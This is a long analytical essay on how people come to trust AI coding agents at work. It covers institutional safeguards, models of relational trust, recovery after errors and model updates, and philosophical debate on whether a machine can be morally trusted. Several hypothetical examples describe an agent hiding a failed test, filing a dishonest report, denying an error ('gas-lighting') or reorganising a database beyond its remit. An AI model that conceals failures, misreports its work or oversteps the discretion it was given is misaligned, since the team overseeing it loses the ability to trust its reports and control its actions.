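As with the stockbroker, an accountant's role justifies some trust in a stranger because accountants must pass exams and answer to a professional body and the law. Most clients expect an accountant to refuse if asked to sign false accounts. Labelling an agent "accountant" gives it none of this backing. Yasseri and colleagues cite research by Köbis and colleagues which found that delegating to machines can make dishonesty easier, because a machine may carry out instructions that a human might reject. People who expect an agent to behave like a human accountant could therefore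 be wrong in the cases where a refusal would protect them.

An AI agent has a role in the sense that people can know its job and its permissions, which is probably enough for them to trust it swiftly. For that trust to be justified, an organisation has to do what a profession does for an accountant, by testing the agent for the job, limiting its access, and making somebody answerable for what it does.

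### What each institution must do to deserve trust

Tielman and colleagues describe one form of trust as the belief that the trustee will keep to a specific contract, meaning any agreed requirement. Separate contracts can cover separate matters, such as privacy and accuracy. For an AI system, the developer is obliged to keep the contract. A team that says it trusts "the safeguards" should be able to list the promises it is counting on and say where each one comes from, since different promises come from the employer, the developer, the auditor and the law.

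The employer decides where the agent works and what it can access. The employer's main duty is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Suppose the agent deploys a faulty change at night under a standing permission. If the employer has not decided who is responsible for such changes, the blame may fall on the engineer who happened to be on duty. A rule that makes the team lead responsible is better, but only if she has the time and the power to withdraw the permission.

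An employer's approval can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Yasseri and colleagues warn that once people build an algorithm's recommendations into routine decisions, local judgements can acquire institutional authority. New staff may assume that somebody examined the agent carefully, when a manager only tried it for an afternoon and nobody has reconsidered the approval since. The employer can prevent this by recording why it approved the agent and for which tasks, and by giving staff a way to contest the decision.

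The company that develops an agent usually learns of its failures first, so customers depend on the company to disclose them. McKnight and Chervany's example of a doctor shows why the developer's motives matter. A patient with a straightforward illness mostly needs the doctor to be competent, and needn't care whether she works for money or out of kindness. Her motives become important when there are several possible treatments and she earns more from one of them. A developer that has found a fault in its product is in a similar position, because disclosing the fault may cost it sales.

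A team's trust in a developer's agent depends on how reliably the developer discloses faults. To use invented figures, suppose the agent has a 10% chance of a serious fault in any quarter, and the team believes the developer promptly reports 90% of such faults. If a quarter passes without a report, the probability of a fault is 0.01/0.91, or about 1%. If the team then learns that the developer reports only half of them in time, that probability rises to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. A late notice therefore does damage beyond the incident it concerns, because it gives the team reason to reconsider every earlier quarter in which it heard nothing.

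An apology does not repair this, and a new promise from the same developer has the same weakness as the old one. A fixed deadline for notices would help more, especially if customers could claim compensation when the developer misses it, or if an outsider could check the incident records and report missing notices.

Developers also make promises in their published policies, such as not releasing a model until it has passed certain tests. A company can usually change such a policy on its own. If it drops a promise openly and explains why, it hasn't deceived anyone, but its customers lose the assurance even if they find the reasons convincing. They also learn something about how firm the company's remaining promises are. A team lead who had counted on the tests needs another reason to accept the next model, such as a contract term or her own tests.

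An auditor checks claims that customers can't check themselves. Its approval is informative only if it rejects some applicants, because a certificate that every applicant receives does not distinguish good agents from bad ones. Customers also need to know what the auditor examined and in which version of the agent, because an update can make an old result irrelevant.

Tielman and colleagues list the seven requirements in the European guidelines for trustworthy AI, which include technical robustness, privacy, fairness, accountability and the well-being of society. Auditors can measure a system's accuracy or robustness against a specification, but fairness and accountability are hard to measure objectively. A single certificate for "trustworthy AI" may therefore combine solid tests of some requirements with somebody's opinion about others.

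The law can bind all the others, even against their will, and it can protect people who have no contract with anyone, such as a customer's customers whose data leaks. Its rules must be enforced, however, because unenforced norms lose their legitimacy, as Knowles and Richards argue in *The Sanction of Authority*.

Bachmann et al. (2007), in *Trust and institutions*, treat legal norms and contracts separately from non-legal institutions such as reputation. A voluntary agreement among AI companies is a non-legal institution, even when a government has arranged it. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers, but not a fine. That risk can still be a reason for trust if outsiders can see a breach. If the companies alone decide what to reveal, the agreement adds little to the promises each had already made on its own.

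The employer, developer, auditor and regulator often depend on one another's information, so they may not give a team four separate layers of protection. A regulator may read the auditor's report, which relies on the developer's logs, while the employer looks only at the certificate. One false log could then mislead all of them and leave the team with much less protection than it thought. An auditor that runs the agent itself, or an employer that keeps its own records, gives the team a check that does not depend on the developer's account.

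### Do policies, audits, labels and reputation change trust?

There is little direct evidence about what produces trust in AI teammates, as distinct from what would justify it. The nearest well-studied case is online shopping, where a customer of an unknown shop also has to depend on a party they cannot monitor.

In *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) modelled trust in online sellers using structural assurance, situational normality, familiarity and the customer's calculation of the seller's incentives. They found that trust was associated with a belief in the website's safety mechanisms and with a typical interface, which fits McKnight and Chervany's two-part account. But most studies in this field are surveys that show correlations, and people may believe that a shop's safety mechanisms work because they already trust the shop.

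The evidence on seals is less encouraging for auditors. *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals* examined three ways for a web business to win a new customer's trust: displaying an icon that certifies its privacy policy, displaying the icon of an industry association, and advertising its good reputation. As its title indicates, the seals were ineffective. A likely explanation is that a seal works only on people who know what it certifies and believe the certifier. The result suggests that a badge on an AI agent's login page may not reassure the team. It is not a reason to dismiss audits of AI agents, because a full audit report is much more informative than an icon on a shopping site.

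Another kind of label identifies the agent as a machine. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) that used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Participants played with a person or a bot, and the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants were told that their partner was a bot. So a label can change behaviour even when the partner's strategy is the same. However, the experiment measured cooperation rather than trust, and the label did not identify who had built or checked the bot.

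According to Yasseri and colleagues, experiments by Makovi and colleagues (2025) showed that rewards and punishments can reduce people's bias against partners they assume to be machines. This suggests that the rules around an interaction affect how people treat a machine, though a game with rewards is very different from a workplace with a regulator.

The largest body of data comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a public survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG that covered 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It had 48,340 respondents, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use*. The results below are from two summaries, Jersey Finance's *Global Study* and The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*.

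| Finding | Share | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Are willing to trust AI systems | 46% | Jersey Finance |
| Use AI regularly | 66% | The New Times |
| Rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy | 66% | The New Times |
| Have made mistakes in their work due to AI | 56% | The New Times |
| Say their workplace has a policy or guidance on generative AI | 40% | Jersey Finance |
| Have had some form of AI training | 39% | Jersey Finance |
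| Believe regulation of AI is needed | 70% | The New Times |
| Believe current regulation is adequate | 43% | Jersey Finance |

If 66% of people use AI regularly and only 46% are willing to trust it, at least 20% must regularly rely on AI without being willing to trust it. Many people also lack the institutional grounds described above, since most report no workplace policy and fewer than half think the present rules are adequate.

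The survey percentages don't show that a policy or a better law would raise trust. Jersey Finance connects the low level of trust with low AI literacy, but the overall percentages don't show whether the people with training are the ones who trust AI. Even if they are, people who already trust AI might be more likely to sign up for training. The questions also concerned AI systems in general, and someone who distrusts "AI" may still trust the agent on their own team.

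Differences between countries raise the same problem. Crowdfund Insider reports that 50% of Australians use AI regularly, 36% are willing to trust it and 78% are concerned about negative outcomes. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that Australians need stronger safeguards and clearer guidance before they fully embrace AI. That may be true, but Australians could also differ from people elsewhere in their experience with AI, what they read about it, or how readily they trust anything new. The survey also ended in January 2025, so it cannot show how any later breach, broken promise or agreement affected people's trust.

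There is even less evidence on how the developer's reputation affects trust. Tielman and colleagues write that an AI system represents the company behind it much as an employee does, and they warn against underestimating the influence of large technology companies' reputations. But they say too little research has examined how trust in a developer affects trust in its system. They also leave open whether trust in the manager who brings an agent into the team carries over to the agent.

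Observing teams at work would not easily settle this, because companies with a good reputation may also build better agents. The design that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used could separate the effects of reputation and quality. Researchers could give several teams the same agent but name a different developer to each, and give other teams a worse agent under the same names. If teams' trust in the same agent varied with the developer named, that would show the effect of reputation. If trust varied with the agent's quality only after some weeks, that would suggest that experience had begun to replace the teams' initial institutional grounds for trust.

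## Relational trust: what grows from working together, and how errors damage it

After six months with a coding agent, a developer rarely thinks about its vendor's audit. He knows from experience that the agent writes careful tests but underestimates how long database changes take, and he plans his own checks around that. Management researchers described this kind of trust between colleagues in the 1990s, and researchers studying robots and automation later adapted their ideas. These ideas fit AI agents imperfectly, because an agent may forget a whole project between sessions or behave differently after an update.

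### Trust between colleagues

*Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995) used data from 194 managers and professionals to separate two bases for trusting a colleague. Cognition-based trust rests on the colleague's competence, reliability and track record. Affect-based trust rests on an emotional bond and concern for the other's welfare. If a colleague's figures are always right, you have enough reason to let her check yours. You would probably also want to believe that she cares about you before telling her that you are struggling with the job.

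*Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* reports a similar difference in what people intend to do. High cognition-based trust could mostly substitute for affect-based trust when people considered relying on someone, but not when they considered disclosing something. A developer may therefore give plenty of work to an agent with a good record while feeling nothing for it. It is less clear whether the disclosure result applies to software, since some people may find it easier to admit ignorance to a program than to a colleague.

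McAllister's way of measuring the two bases of trust is disputed. After a critical review and meta-analysis, Legood and colleagues advised researchers in 2023 not to use his definitions or scales, because they do not adequately separate thought from feeling. A high score for affective trust in an AI agent may therefore partly reflect the agent's good work.

Lewicki and Bunker (1996), in *Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships*, proposed that trust can develop through three stages as people get to know each other. Calculus-based trust comes from weighing gains and losses, including the penalties for breaking one's word. As people deal with each other repeatedly, they learn to predict each other, and their trust becomes knowledge-based. Identification-based trust comes from shared values and mutual understanding. A relationship can also fall back to an earlier stage.

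The first two stages apply fairly easily to an AI agent. A team may begin with a trial in which the agent only touches code that is easy to fix, and the vendor loses the contract if the trial goes badly. Months later, the developers can predict where the agent will need help. Identification is harder to apply. You can expect a colleague who shares the team's values to act well in a situation that nobody has discussed. A developer may feel the same about an agent that writes "we" and always seems to want what the team wants, but he has only observed that its choices have suited the team so far. This is still knowledge of its past behaviour, which becomes a weaker guide as new situations differ more from the old ones.

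### What a working relationship requires of an agent

Colleagues usually adapt to each other without anyone designing the process, but a machine's ability to adapt has to be designed. Chiou and Lee made adaptation central to their 2021 account of trust in automation. In their model, which the National Academies reproduce, trust develops through repeated exchanges between a person and an automated agent, and through their outcomes. Chiou and Lee use the term "responsivity" for how effectively the automation adapts to the person and the situation, including how it responds to common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people working together share.

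Suppose the operations engineer tells the agent that nobody deploys on the day before a public holiday. A responsive agent postpones its next change. If the lead then requests a deployment on such a day, the agent asks whether she wants to make an exception. An agent that deploys anyway and clearly explains its reasoning is transparent but not responsive. The National Academies' committee thinks responsivity may be a more useful concept for teamwork than transparency, because an explanation alone gives people no way to influence what the agent does.

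The committee also describes "strain tests", situations in which one team member can help another only by giving something up. Passing such a test is known to strengthen trust. A human colleague who gives up her evening to help fix an outage shows that she puts the team ahead of her comfort. An agent has no free time to sacrifice, and the employer pays for its computing time. It could interrupt its assigned task to help, which would show that it sets priorities well, but this seems weaker evidence of goodwill than the colleague's sacrifice.

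de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, proposed a way to describe the whole history of a relationship. They call it "relationship equity", an emotional resource that grows with each positive act and shrinks with each negative one. They took the idea partly from John Gottman's research on couples, which tracked positive and negative expressions from moment to moment. A relationship with a lot of equity may absorb a disappointment, while one with negative equity may suffer from even a small one.

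De Visser and colleagues suggest plotting the running total of positive minus negative acts and measuring equity as the area under that curve, so the order of events matters. Suppose an agent does six helpful things and then two annoying ones, each worth one point. The running total goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, which adds up to an equity of 30. If the two annoying things come first, the total still ends at 4, but it goes −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which adds up to only 6.

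They also predict that teams with little equity will write more formal work agreements, while teams with a lot will rely on informal habits. A work agreement specifies who owes what to whom, and under which conditions. For example, the agent must ask the lead for permission whenever a change affects payments. The theory is a set of propositions for others to test. If this one is right, a team that gets on well with its agent may drop the payment rule because it no longer feels necessary, although the agent's friendliness has no bearing on whether it handles payments safely.

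Both accounts depend on repeated contact, memory, responsiveness and reasonably stable behaviour. Repeated contact is easy with AI agents, since a developer can give one dozens of tasks in a day. But the developer learns from a task only if they see how it turned out. A fault in a backup script may stay hidden until somebody needs the backup, and until then the script counts in the agent's favour.

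The developer remembers last month's argument about naming conventions, but an agent may start each session with only its instructions and the files it can open. The team can solve part of this problem by keeping its rules and lessons in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. The developer's relationship with the agent then depends on a document that his colleagues can edit. If one of them deletes the line about public holidays, the agent stops taking those holidays into account for everyone on the team.

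### Meeting an AI teammate

Affection usually takes time, so one would expect an AI newcomer to start with less of it than a human newcomer. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, tested this online with 127 people, 74% of them students. Participants imagined being the marketing expert on a five-member team organising a book launch and tour. They read profiles of their teammates and learned that the work was going well. Then the data analyst left for another project, and a replacement arrived. The replacement's profile listed the same skills for all participants, but it described a "data analyst AI agent" to 59 of them and a "data analyst" to the other 68.

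| Rating, from 1 to 5 | AI newcomer | Human newcomer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | 3.75 | 4.02 | 0.011 |
| Cognitive trust | 4.24 | 4.28 | 0.767 |
| Affective trust | 3.58 | 4.02 | below 0.01 |

Participants judged the AI about as competent and reliable as the human, but felt less warmth towards it. Georganta and Ulfert also asked them how the team should divide its tasks and handle a change of plan, and treated more collective choices as signs of greater trust. These choices did not differ between the groups, but they are a weak test of trust in the new analyst, because someone may prefer collective decisions for unrelated reasons.

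Nobody in the experiment worked with an AI or with the imagined team. The results therefore describe a starting point for relational trust and can't show whether the gap in warmth would have closed after a month. The experiment used McAllister's scale to measure affective trust. Those scores correlated at 0.50 with scores for cognitive trust, so the two were related but far from identical.

How people talk about a machine they work with gives some indication of how they see it. In a simulated reconnaissance flight, 44 participants worked in pairs with a synthetic pilot, and researchers counted the words that treated the pilot as a person or as an object. People who used more objectifying language tended to find the pilot less trustworthy and less human-like. Personifying language did not correlate with either judgement, although the people in the two human roles became more alike over time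 in how much they personified the pilot and how much they trusted it. Neither kind of language was related to the team's performance.

The researchers concluded that people personify machines to make communication easier. "He wants the new coordinates" is quicker to say than a sentence that avoids treating the machine pilot as a person. A manager who overhears developers calling their agent "she" therefore learns little about whether they trust it, though an insult such as "that stupid script" may be a better clue.

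In some experiments on machine teammates, the machine is less autonomous than participants believe. Cohen et al. told people that they were searching a collapsed hotel with an autonomous rescue robot, in a simulation built on the game platform Roblox. The robot did basic navigation by itself, but a trained experimenter controlled it. Such experiments can show how people respond to a partner they believe is a robot, but they are less informative about trust after months of real errors, because a human operator makes different mistakes from a program.

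### A model of how successes and failures add up

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model mathematically how trust changes with experience. They started from three earlier findings: present trust depends on trust a moment earlier, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes as a person gains experience with the same machine.

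Their model represents trust as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). At any time, this number follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Good experiences increase α and bad ones increase β. The model's prediction of trust is the mean of the distribution:

trust = α / (α + β)

After each success, α rises by a fixed amount, *s*, and after each failure, β rises by a fixed amount, *f*. Each person has their own *s*, *f* and starting values of α and β. For most participants in the data Guo and Yang analysed, *f* was larger than *s*.

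Suppose a developer starts with α = 4 and β = 1, so his trust is 4/5, or 0.80. Each success adds 0.5 to his α, and each failure adds 2 to his β. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 4 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 16 successes | 12 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Another failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 16 more successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |

The first failure lowers his trust by 0.23, while a success at the start would have raised it by less than 0.02. The unequal weights explain only part of this difference. His trust also started high, so it had more room to fall than to rise. Even if a success also counted for 2, it would raise his trust only from 0.80 to 0.86. With the original weights and the same starting total (α + β = 5), a success would change his trust more than a failure only if his trust started below about 0.24.

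The second failure lowers his trust by only 0.09, because he now has more experience to set against it. This resembles the claim that relationship equity absorbs disappointments. But the longer history doesn't shorten his recovery. He still needs 16 successes to get back to 0.80, because each failure adds the same 2 to β.

The model also predicts where trust will settle. If the machine succeeds in a constant share *r* of its tasks, trust approaches

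*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Our developer's trust stays at 0.80 if an agent succeeds 16 times out of 17, and ends up at about 0.69 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Both levels are below the agent's success rate, but they may not be under-trust. If a failed deployment harms the team four times as much as a successful one helps it, it is sensible to count failures more heavily when deciding how much to depend on the agent.

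Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in an earlier experiment. Participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. An automatic detector, set to be 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, helped them check. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials over about an hour. The model predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings, and then one more rating every ten trials.

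The model's typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had modified them to use only the detector's performance, without other inputs such as how often people intervened. The new model's error rose to 0.085 when it received a rating only every 25 trials.

The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types. Bayesian decision makers changed their trust roughly as the model predicts, oscillators' trust fluctuated strongly, and disbelievers' trust stayed low throughout. Four participants reported very low trust almost every time, whatever the detector did. On a software team, more good work by the agent might never persuade a colleague like that.

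The Beta model and relationship equity also differ on whether the order of successes and failures matters. In the Beta model, six successes and two failures lead to the same trust in any order, because only the totals matter. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found that both the timing and the severity of an AI's errors affect people's willingness to rely on it. This counts against the simple Beta model, which treats a typing mistake and a deleted database as equal failures. The model could weight each failure by its severity, but somebody would then have to decide how severe it was.

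### When an update changes the agent overnight

Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant, and they name this as a limitation. A vendor can break that assumption overnight by replacing the language model behind an agent. The name and interface stay the same, so the developer may keep trusting the agent based on his experience with the previous version. The new version may be better on average but still fail at a task he had stopped checking.

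The Beta model shows why an experienced user may be slow to notice that an agent has become less reliable. Suppose a developer with a long history has α = 80 and β = 20, and a newcomer has α = 4 and β = 1. Both have a trust of 0.80, and both use the weights from the example above. After an update the agent succeeds in only half its tasks, so on average each task adds 0.25 to α and 1 to β. The newcomer's trust falls to 0.50 after about four tasks, and the experienced developer's falls to the same level after about 80.

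A long record would be excellent evidence if the agent were still the same, so he isn't being stubborn, but he is mistaken to apply all of it to a different agent. If he kept only a tenth of the record after the update (α = 8 and β = 2), his trust would still start at 0.80 but fall to 0.50 after about eight tasks. How much of the record to keep depends on how much has changed. A detailed list of changes from the vendor gives customers some basis for deciding, and a team can also rerun a set of old tasks before restoring the agent's permissions.

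An update can damage the relationship even when it improves the agent's ability. Developers who have learned that the agent asks before deleting files will be unprepared if the new version deletes them without asking. A developer who liked the old agent's manner may also feel they are now working with a stranger. A test of coding skill might miss either problem, so the team should check the agent's habits as well as its results.

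Trust can also become outdated when the agent stays the same. The National Academies' committee warns of "concept drift", in which current situations differ from those the AI was trained for. If the team moves to a new payment provider, the agent's two good years with the old one are weaker evidence of how well it will handle its next payment change. The committee adds that people may distrust an AI that performs well, because it acts on information they don't have. The agent might refuse to deploy because of a security notice that nobody else has seen, and look uncooperative until it shows the team the notice.

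### Repair after ordinary errors

In the Beta model only good work restores trust, but people also try to repair it by talking. De Visser and colleagues list possible responses to an error, including an apology, an explanation of the cause, a promise to improve, and a denial of fault. They predict that repair works if it is well timed and proportionate to the failure. Their list even includes "gas-lighting", the claim that no error happened, so it describes what might raise trust, not what an agent ought to do.

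Suppose the agent's change makes the customer search page very slow. It could apologise, explain that it had tested the change on a small database, and promise to use a full-sized one next time. The apology may make the conversation more pleasant, but it doesn't make another slow page less likely. The developers can check the explanation by running the test again. If it is correct, they know more precisely when to trust the agent, and they needn't doubt its work on unrelated pages. They have good reason to believe the promise only if something makes the agent keep it, such as a new rule in the file it reads at the start of each session. If another page is slow a week later, they have less reason to believe the next promise.

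How much an error damages trust depends on how serious it is. The University at Buffalo (2025) described a study by Sanjukta Das Smith, Laura Amo and Victoria Gonzalez, in which more than 300 working adults read about using AI for decisions at work. The researchers described the AI either neutrally or as highly competent, then told participants that it had made no errors, minor errors or major ones. Describing the AI as competent raised trust and made people more forgiving of minor errors. After a major error, trust fell sharply whichever description they had read.

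Smith told the university that "no amount of positive framing can recover it". The experiment supports a narrower claim, since it compared one positive description with a neutral one, and the praise came before the error. It also did not test whether trust recovers after weeks of good work. Participants read about an imagined AI, so they had no history with it to weigh against the error. Their collapse in trust may be more like a new customer's reaction than that of a developer who has worked well with an AI for two years.

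These findings concern ordinary errors of competence. If the agent had hidden the slow page from the team, a promise to test more carefully would not have addressed the problem, because the team would have had reason to doubt its honesty.

### Lowering trust that is too high

Sometimes the agent should try to lower people's trust. De Visser and colleagues call this trust dampening and recommend it after a lucky success, or after a mistake that nobody has noticed. They also see a need for it early on, because people tend to expect too much of new machines. An agent can state its limits, admit low confidence in a particular task, ask for help, or show people an example of how it fails.

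The right response depends on whether the agent predicted the problem. De Visser and colleagues borrow four terms from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise.

| Did the agent predict a failure? | Did it fail? | Term | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Hit | Warn beforehand, and refer back to the warning afterwards |
| Yes | No | False alarm | The warning may lower trust unnecessarily |
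| No | Yes | Miss | Repair trust |
| No | No | Correct rejection | Nothing special |

A good warning lowers trust only in the change that deserves it. An agent could avoid every miss by warning about everything, but the developer would then not know which changes to check. Suppose that 12 of the agent's next 100 changes will fail. If it warns about 20 changes and 10 of those fail, the developer knows to check these 20 carefully, and only two of the other 80 (2.5%) are faulty. If it attaches the same warning to all 100, he knows only that 12% will fail, and he will probably stop reading the warnings.

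Vendors have a reason to neglect dampening, since advertising a product's weaknesses may reduce sales. But the Buffalo researchers advise companies not to exaggerate what AI can do, because employees who feel misled will be hard to win back. They also recommend teaching staff how AI works and why it occasionally makes mistakes. Their experiment did not test such training, though the advice fits the idea that failures damage trust less when people expect them.

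### Is warmth towards an agent a mistake?

People who feel affective trust normally believe that the other person cares about them too. An agent that writes "I'm sorry you had such a rough night" to the operations engineer may not care about him at all, and his warmth towards it would then be one-sided. The agent's friendly tone may also mislead him. Making an agent sound friendly is easier than making it reliable, and a user who likes an agent may check its work less. De Visser and colleagues list politeness and human-like features among the ways to make a machine transparent, but an agent can be polite whether or not its code works.

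Friendly design does not always raise trust, so it may mislead some people but not others. In one set of experiments, people from several countries held open-ended conversations with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Making the chatbot more human-like led people to see it as more human, and often to engage with it more, but it did not raise everyone's trust. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, showed 1,530 American adults a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system", and that answered in text alone or with speech as well. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, consistently saw it as less human-like, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate.

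A defender of relational trust can also reply that it doesn't require the agent to return affection. The developer who doubles the agent's time estimates has learned how it behaves, and that knowledge would be just as useful if the agent had no feelings. Warmth can be useful too. If people disclose more to those they feel close to, a developer who is at ease with the agent may admit sooner that he is confused and get help before he breaks something.

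The reply works for knowledge gained from experience, but only partly for warmth. Feeling at ease with an agent is a fair reason to ask it a question, but it doesn't justify letting the agent deploy without review. Even confiding in an agent carries a risk that confiding in a friend doesn't, because whatever the engineer says about a customer or a colleague may be stored on the vendor's servers.

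## Moral trust: whether an AI agent can be its object

The operations engineer on the software team believes that the coding agent would report a problem even if nobody checked, so people can clearly have moral trust in a machine. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine is the kind of thing that warrants it. If it isn't, an engineer who feels betrayed by an agent's dishonest report is mistaken, and any blame belongs to a person.

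### Disappointment and betrayal

Much of the modern debate goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier noted that moral philosophers had said very little about trust, and asked how trusting people differs from merely relying on them. She answered that trust depends on the other person's good will, while mere reliance may depend on habit, fear or self-interest. Suppose someone has poisoned food in the local shop, and the customers have nowhere else to go. They can rely on the shopkeeper to guard against poisoners because he wants to make a profit. They may also trust him, if they think he wants them to be safe.

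The difference shows when something goes wrong. The philosopher Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits, most famously his daily walk, that his neighbours told the time by them. Baier writes that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down. He didn't keep his hours for their sake. But if a friend had offered to wake them and then forgotten, they would have had reason to complain about her.

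Baier writes that people who trust others can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* observes that most later writers ignore the possibility of being let down and treat betrayal as the mark of trust. Forgetting to wake a friend lets her down, but calling it a betrayal would be odd, because betrayal seems to involve something worse, such as disloyalty or deceit. Someone who argues that a machine can't be trusted because it can't betray anyone therefore also has to show that it can't let anyone down.

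Baier also describes trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with something valuable and leaves them some discretion over how to look after it. A trustee can fail by doing too much, like a babysitter who starts painting the nursery purple because they think it would look better. This part of her account fits an AI agent easily. The lead entrusts the agent with the live service and lets it choose how to deploy a change. If the agent also reorganises the customer database because the new layout is tidier, it has made the same mistake as the babysitter. But the good will in Baier's account is hard to find in the agent.

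### What trust adds to reliance

Most philosophers agree with Baier that trust is more than reliance, but they disagree about what else it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out the main proposals.

Richard Holton (1994) pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Holton therefore distinguished trust from reliance by the trustor's attitude. Unlike someone who relies on an alarm clock, someone who trusts takes what he calls the participant stance, which means treating the other as a person responsible for their actions and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail.

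Katherine Hawley objected that people can take the participant stance without trusting. In her example, a man comes to rely on his partner to cook dinner every night. He sees her as a responsible person, but he knows that she doesn't want her cooking to become a matter of trust, and he needn't feel betrayed if she doesn't cook one night. Other critics note that Holton doesn't explain when a feeling of betrayal is justified. This gap matters for AI because a developer might be ready to feel betrayed by an agent and be wrong to feel that way.

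Margaret Urban Walker distinguishes predictive expectations, that someone will do something, from normative expectations, that they should. The operations engineer's expectation that his monitoring screen will load is only predictive. His expectation that his colleagues will tell him about an outage is also normative, and he can hold it against them if they don't.

Karen Jones (1996) kept Baier's appeal to good will but added that the trustor must expect the trustee to be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. This explains why trust can be unwelcome, since people often mind being counted on even though they rarely mind being thought kind. Jones later gave up the appeal to good will. If good will means friendly feeling, it leaves out many strangers whom we trust, and if it covers every decent motive, it tells us hardly anything. On her later account, a trustworthy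 person is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Her motive might be love, duty or conscientiousness, but she cannot be indifferent to the person counting on her.

Hawley (2014) dropped motives altogether. On her commitment account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. The commitment may be spoken or unspoken, and it can come with a role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a person who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague could plan on eating the leftovers, but this would be reliance rather than trust, because the person has made no commitment to feed him.

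Hawley's account also has counterexamples. Andrew Kirton describes a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. The officers were fairly safe on lifeboats while enlisted men like him struggled in the water. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, and felt betrayed when they followed it. If he did trust them, he trusted them to break a commitment.

### The case against morally trusting an AI agent

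Holton, Jones and Hawley were writing about people, but each of their accounts seems to require something that a machine lacks. The resulting argument against moral trust in AI agents has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral trust is fitting only towards a party that can hold commitments or respond to being counted on.
2. AI agents can do neither.
3. So people can rely on AI agents, but moral trust in them is never fitting.

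Mark Ryan argued in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that AI can be relied on but not trusted. He distinguished three accounts of trust. The rational account requires only a prediction of what the trustee will do. The affective account requires the trustee to feel something towards the trustor, and the normative account requires the trustee to be responsible for its actions. Ryan argued that AI can satisfy only the rational account, which he regards as an account of reliability. He recommended replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", or dropping the phrase.

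*Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) reports that most philosophers who have written on the subject think an AI agent cannot be an object of moral trust, though for different reasons. Joanna Bryson argues that trust is a relationship between peers, and that software is not our peer. But this would also rule out a patient's trust in a surgeon and a small child's trust in a parent. Fabio Fossa argues more convincingly that people can choose between competing purposes, so we can hold them to account for a choice and demand that they justify it. On his account, a machine has only the purposes its designers gave it, so when it fails we can be disappointed only in how it functions.

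The sceptics also worry that if a team treats its agent as the wrongdoer, the people who built and sold it may escape blame. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2025) reports that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European guidelines for trustworthy AI, insisted that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. It also cites an analysis by Laux and colleagues, who see the official emphasis on trustworthiness as a strategy to get people to use AI more.

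Hawley holds that to distrust someone is to believe they have a commitment and to decline to rely on them to meet it. If the sceptics are right that an agent can't have commitments, then on her account the team can't properly distrust it either. After it hides a failed test, they can only stop relying on its reports.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to resist it has to reject one of them.

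### Can we trust things that have no commitments?

Several philosophers reject the first premise because they think trust does not require a trustee that has commitments or responds to being counted on. C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, in which we rely on something and stop asking whether it is reliable. In this sense, a climber can trust a rope, and a developer can trust the report "all tests passed" by moving on without wondering whether the list of tests is complete.

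Nguyen's account captures a difference that Ryan's leaves out, between relying on a thing while watching it and relying on it without a thought. It also explains why a false report upsets people more than an ordinary bug, since they have to question many things they had come to take for granted. But the climber doesn't think the rope is honest. Nguyen shows that people can trust something that has no mind, which leaves open whether they can place moral trust in it.

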